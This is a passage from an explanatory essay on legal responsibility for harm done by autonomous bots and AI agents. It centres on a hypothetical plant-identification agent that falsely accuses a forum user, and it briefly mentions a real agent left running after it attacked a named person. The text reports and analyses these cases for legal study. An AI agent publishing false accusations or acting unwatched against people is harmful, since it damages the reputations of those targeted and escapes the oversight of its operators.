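Police and prosecutors have faced similar questions about much simpler bots. In February 2015, Dutch police questioned Jeffry van der Goot, a programmer in Amsterdam, about a Twitter bot that assembled new sentences from pieces of his old tweets. It had produced what looked like a threat to kill people at an event in the city, apparently while exchanging messages with another bot. The police asked him to take the bot down, and he did.

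Van der Goot had chosen the source text and the method but not the sentence the bot produced, so a prosecutor would have struggled to prove that he meant to threaten anyone. American prosecutors would face a similar obstacle today, because *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) requires them to show that a speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat. That would be much easier to prove against an operator who left the bot running after its first threat than against one who was surprised by that threat.

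The other bot, the *Random Darknet Shopper*, belonged to the Swiss art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik. It had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week on randomly chosen goods from an online black market. Its purchases included ecstasy pills and a fake Hungarian passport, and the artists displayed what it bought at a gallery in St. Gallen. Prosecutors seized the exhibits in January 2015. Three months later they returned everything except the drugs, which they destroyed, and decided not to charge the artists.

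The prosecutors accepted that showing the drugs was justified because the work was meant to provoke public debate. They didn't rely on the fact that the bot had chosen the drugs. That would have been a poor reason, since the artists had sent it to a market where it was likely to buy them. Neither case went to trial, so neither set a precedent.

### The forum's own liability

Joan might prefer to sue the forum, which is easier to find than Maria and may have more money. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) will usually stop her. Under this law, courts can't treat a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The forum generally keeps its protection even if Joan complains and the moderators leave the post up. Section 230 doesn't protect a platform from federal criminal charges or from lawsuits over material it helped to create.

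The law defines the "someone else" as a person or entity at least partly responsible for creating the information. FernFinder is neither a person nor an entity, but Maria set it up and wrote its instructions, so the post probably counts as hers for this purpose. A forum that ran its own plant-identification agent would have a weaker defence, because the false statement would arguably be the forum's own.

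The EU's Digital Services Act gives Joan more leverage. Under the Act, a platform isn't liable for illegal content posted by a user as long as it doesn't know about the content and removes it promptly after finding out. The forum doesn't have to check every post in advance, but it can lose this protection if a complaint makes the illegality clear and the moderators do nothing.

Companies have less protection for what their own AI produces, at least in Germany. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for the AI summaries in its search results. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), by contrast, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement,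 partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the host hadn't shown that the company was careless. The two decisions suggest that a notice such as "FernFinder can make mistakes" may protect Maria better in one country than in another, though neither makes a forum liable for a user's bot.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that the difficulty goes deeper than gaps in particular statutes. Andreas Matthias gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It can be set out as follows:

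1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and control it.
2. A machine that learns changes its own rules while it runs, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
3. So neither of them is responsible for what it does as a result.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

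Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

The first premise is the easiest to attack. The dog owner in Slavkovik's comparison couldn't have predicted which child the dog would bite, but is still to blame for taking an obvious risk. The same reasoning applies to Maria if she gave an unpredictable agent a public account and stopped reading its posts.

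A defender of Matthias can reply that this makes her responsible for taking the risk, not for the accusation itself. The distinction matters for blame and punishment. Most people would judge a careless operator less harshly than one who set out to ruin Joan, even if the post was identical. It matters much less for compensation, because negligence law can make a careless person pay for all the harm they caused, even if they didn't intend it.

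The second premise is partly true of current agents. FernFinder's model doesn't normally change between calls, but its memory does, and the agent may edit its own instruction file. Maria can't predict each post, but she can limit what the agent can do by deciding which tools it has, whether it can edit that file and whether a person approves its posts.

These replies narrow the gap but don't close it. If Maria took every reasonable precaution and the harm was still unforeseeable, she may deserve no blame at all. The same is true in some ordinary accidents. When a healthy driver faints at the wheel, the law has to decide who bears the loss even though no one is at fault. Strict liability and insurance can settle who pays, but a prosecutor shouldn't charge someone with a crime when no one is guilty.

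If FernFinder is orphaned and posts the accusation months after Maria's death, Joan has no living operator to sue. She might claim against Maria's estate, arguing that Maria was careless to leave the bot with no expiry date, but she would have to persuade a court that Maria's duty of care extended that far.

Many legal rules depend on what a defendant knew or intended, but an AI has no intentions to examine. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging the people and companies who design and deploy an AI by objective standards. A court would ask whether those people and companies took the care the law requires, or treat them as intending the foreseeable results of what they set running. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a lower standard of care by replacing a human worker with software.

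Their approach suits negligence and product liability, where courts already use objective standards. It is less suited to serious crimes, because punishing someone for what a reasonable person would have foreseen treats carelessness much like malice. US constitutional law also limits it in defamation cases. A public figure must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and legislators can't replace that with a test of reasonable care.

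### One false post, three findings

The result of Joan's case depends on what investigators find out about the post. If US law applies and Joan is a private person, she has to prove that the accusation is a false statement of fact about her, that the defendant published it to others and that the defendant was at least negligent about whether it was true. She may also have to prove her losses, although many states presume harm when someone falsely accuses a person of misconduct in their business.

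| | Maria ordered the post | Maria failed to watch the bot | A thief had hijacked the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who published it | Maria | Probably Maria, through her bot | The thief |
| What Joan must prove about Maria | She was careless about the truth, or lied | A careful operator would have expected and prevented such a post | Her poor security makes her answerable for the thief's act |
| Maria's best defence | The statement was true, or only an opinion | She took reasonable precautions | She didn't publish it |
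| Joan's prospects against Maria | Good | Uncertain | Poor |

If Maria told FernFinder to accuse Joan, the bot's part in choosing the words makes almost no difference to Maria's legal responsibility. She is in the same position as someone who asks an assistant to write a nasty letter and then posts it. If Maria knew the accusation was false, Joan may also be able to claim punitive damages, which a court awards to punish the defendant.

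If nobody ordered the post, the case depends on how careful Maria was. Joan would look for earlier complaints about false claims, for instructions that encouraged the bot to be combative, and for any easy safeguard that Maria had ignored. In California, Maria couldn't defend herself by saying that the bot acted on its own, but she could produce evidence that it had posted for months without accusing anyone. If Joan were a public figure, her claim would probably fail, because Maria couldn't have known that a post was false if she had never read it.

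Maria's legal position gets worse once Joan complains. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court held that a bar owner could be liable for an insulting message that a stranger wrote on the toilet wall, because the bar left it there after a complaint. Maria has a closer connection to FernFinder's post than the owner had to the graffiti. The operator of MJ Rathbun left that agent running for six days after it attacked Scott Shambaugh, and would have faced a similar argument if the attack had been defamatory.

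If a thief wrote the accusation, Joan's claim is against the thief, whom she may never find. She could argue that Maria was negligent to use "fern123" as the server's password. American courts are often unwilling to make one person pay for another's deliberate wrong, and they are especially cautious when the only loss is financial. Joan would have a stronger case over harm done after Maria learned of the theft. If Maria ignored the forum's calls for a week and the thief repeated the accusation, Joan could argue that changing the password would have prevented the second post.
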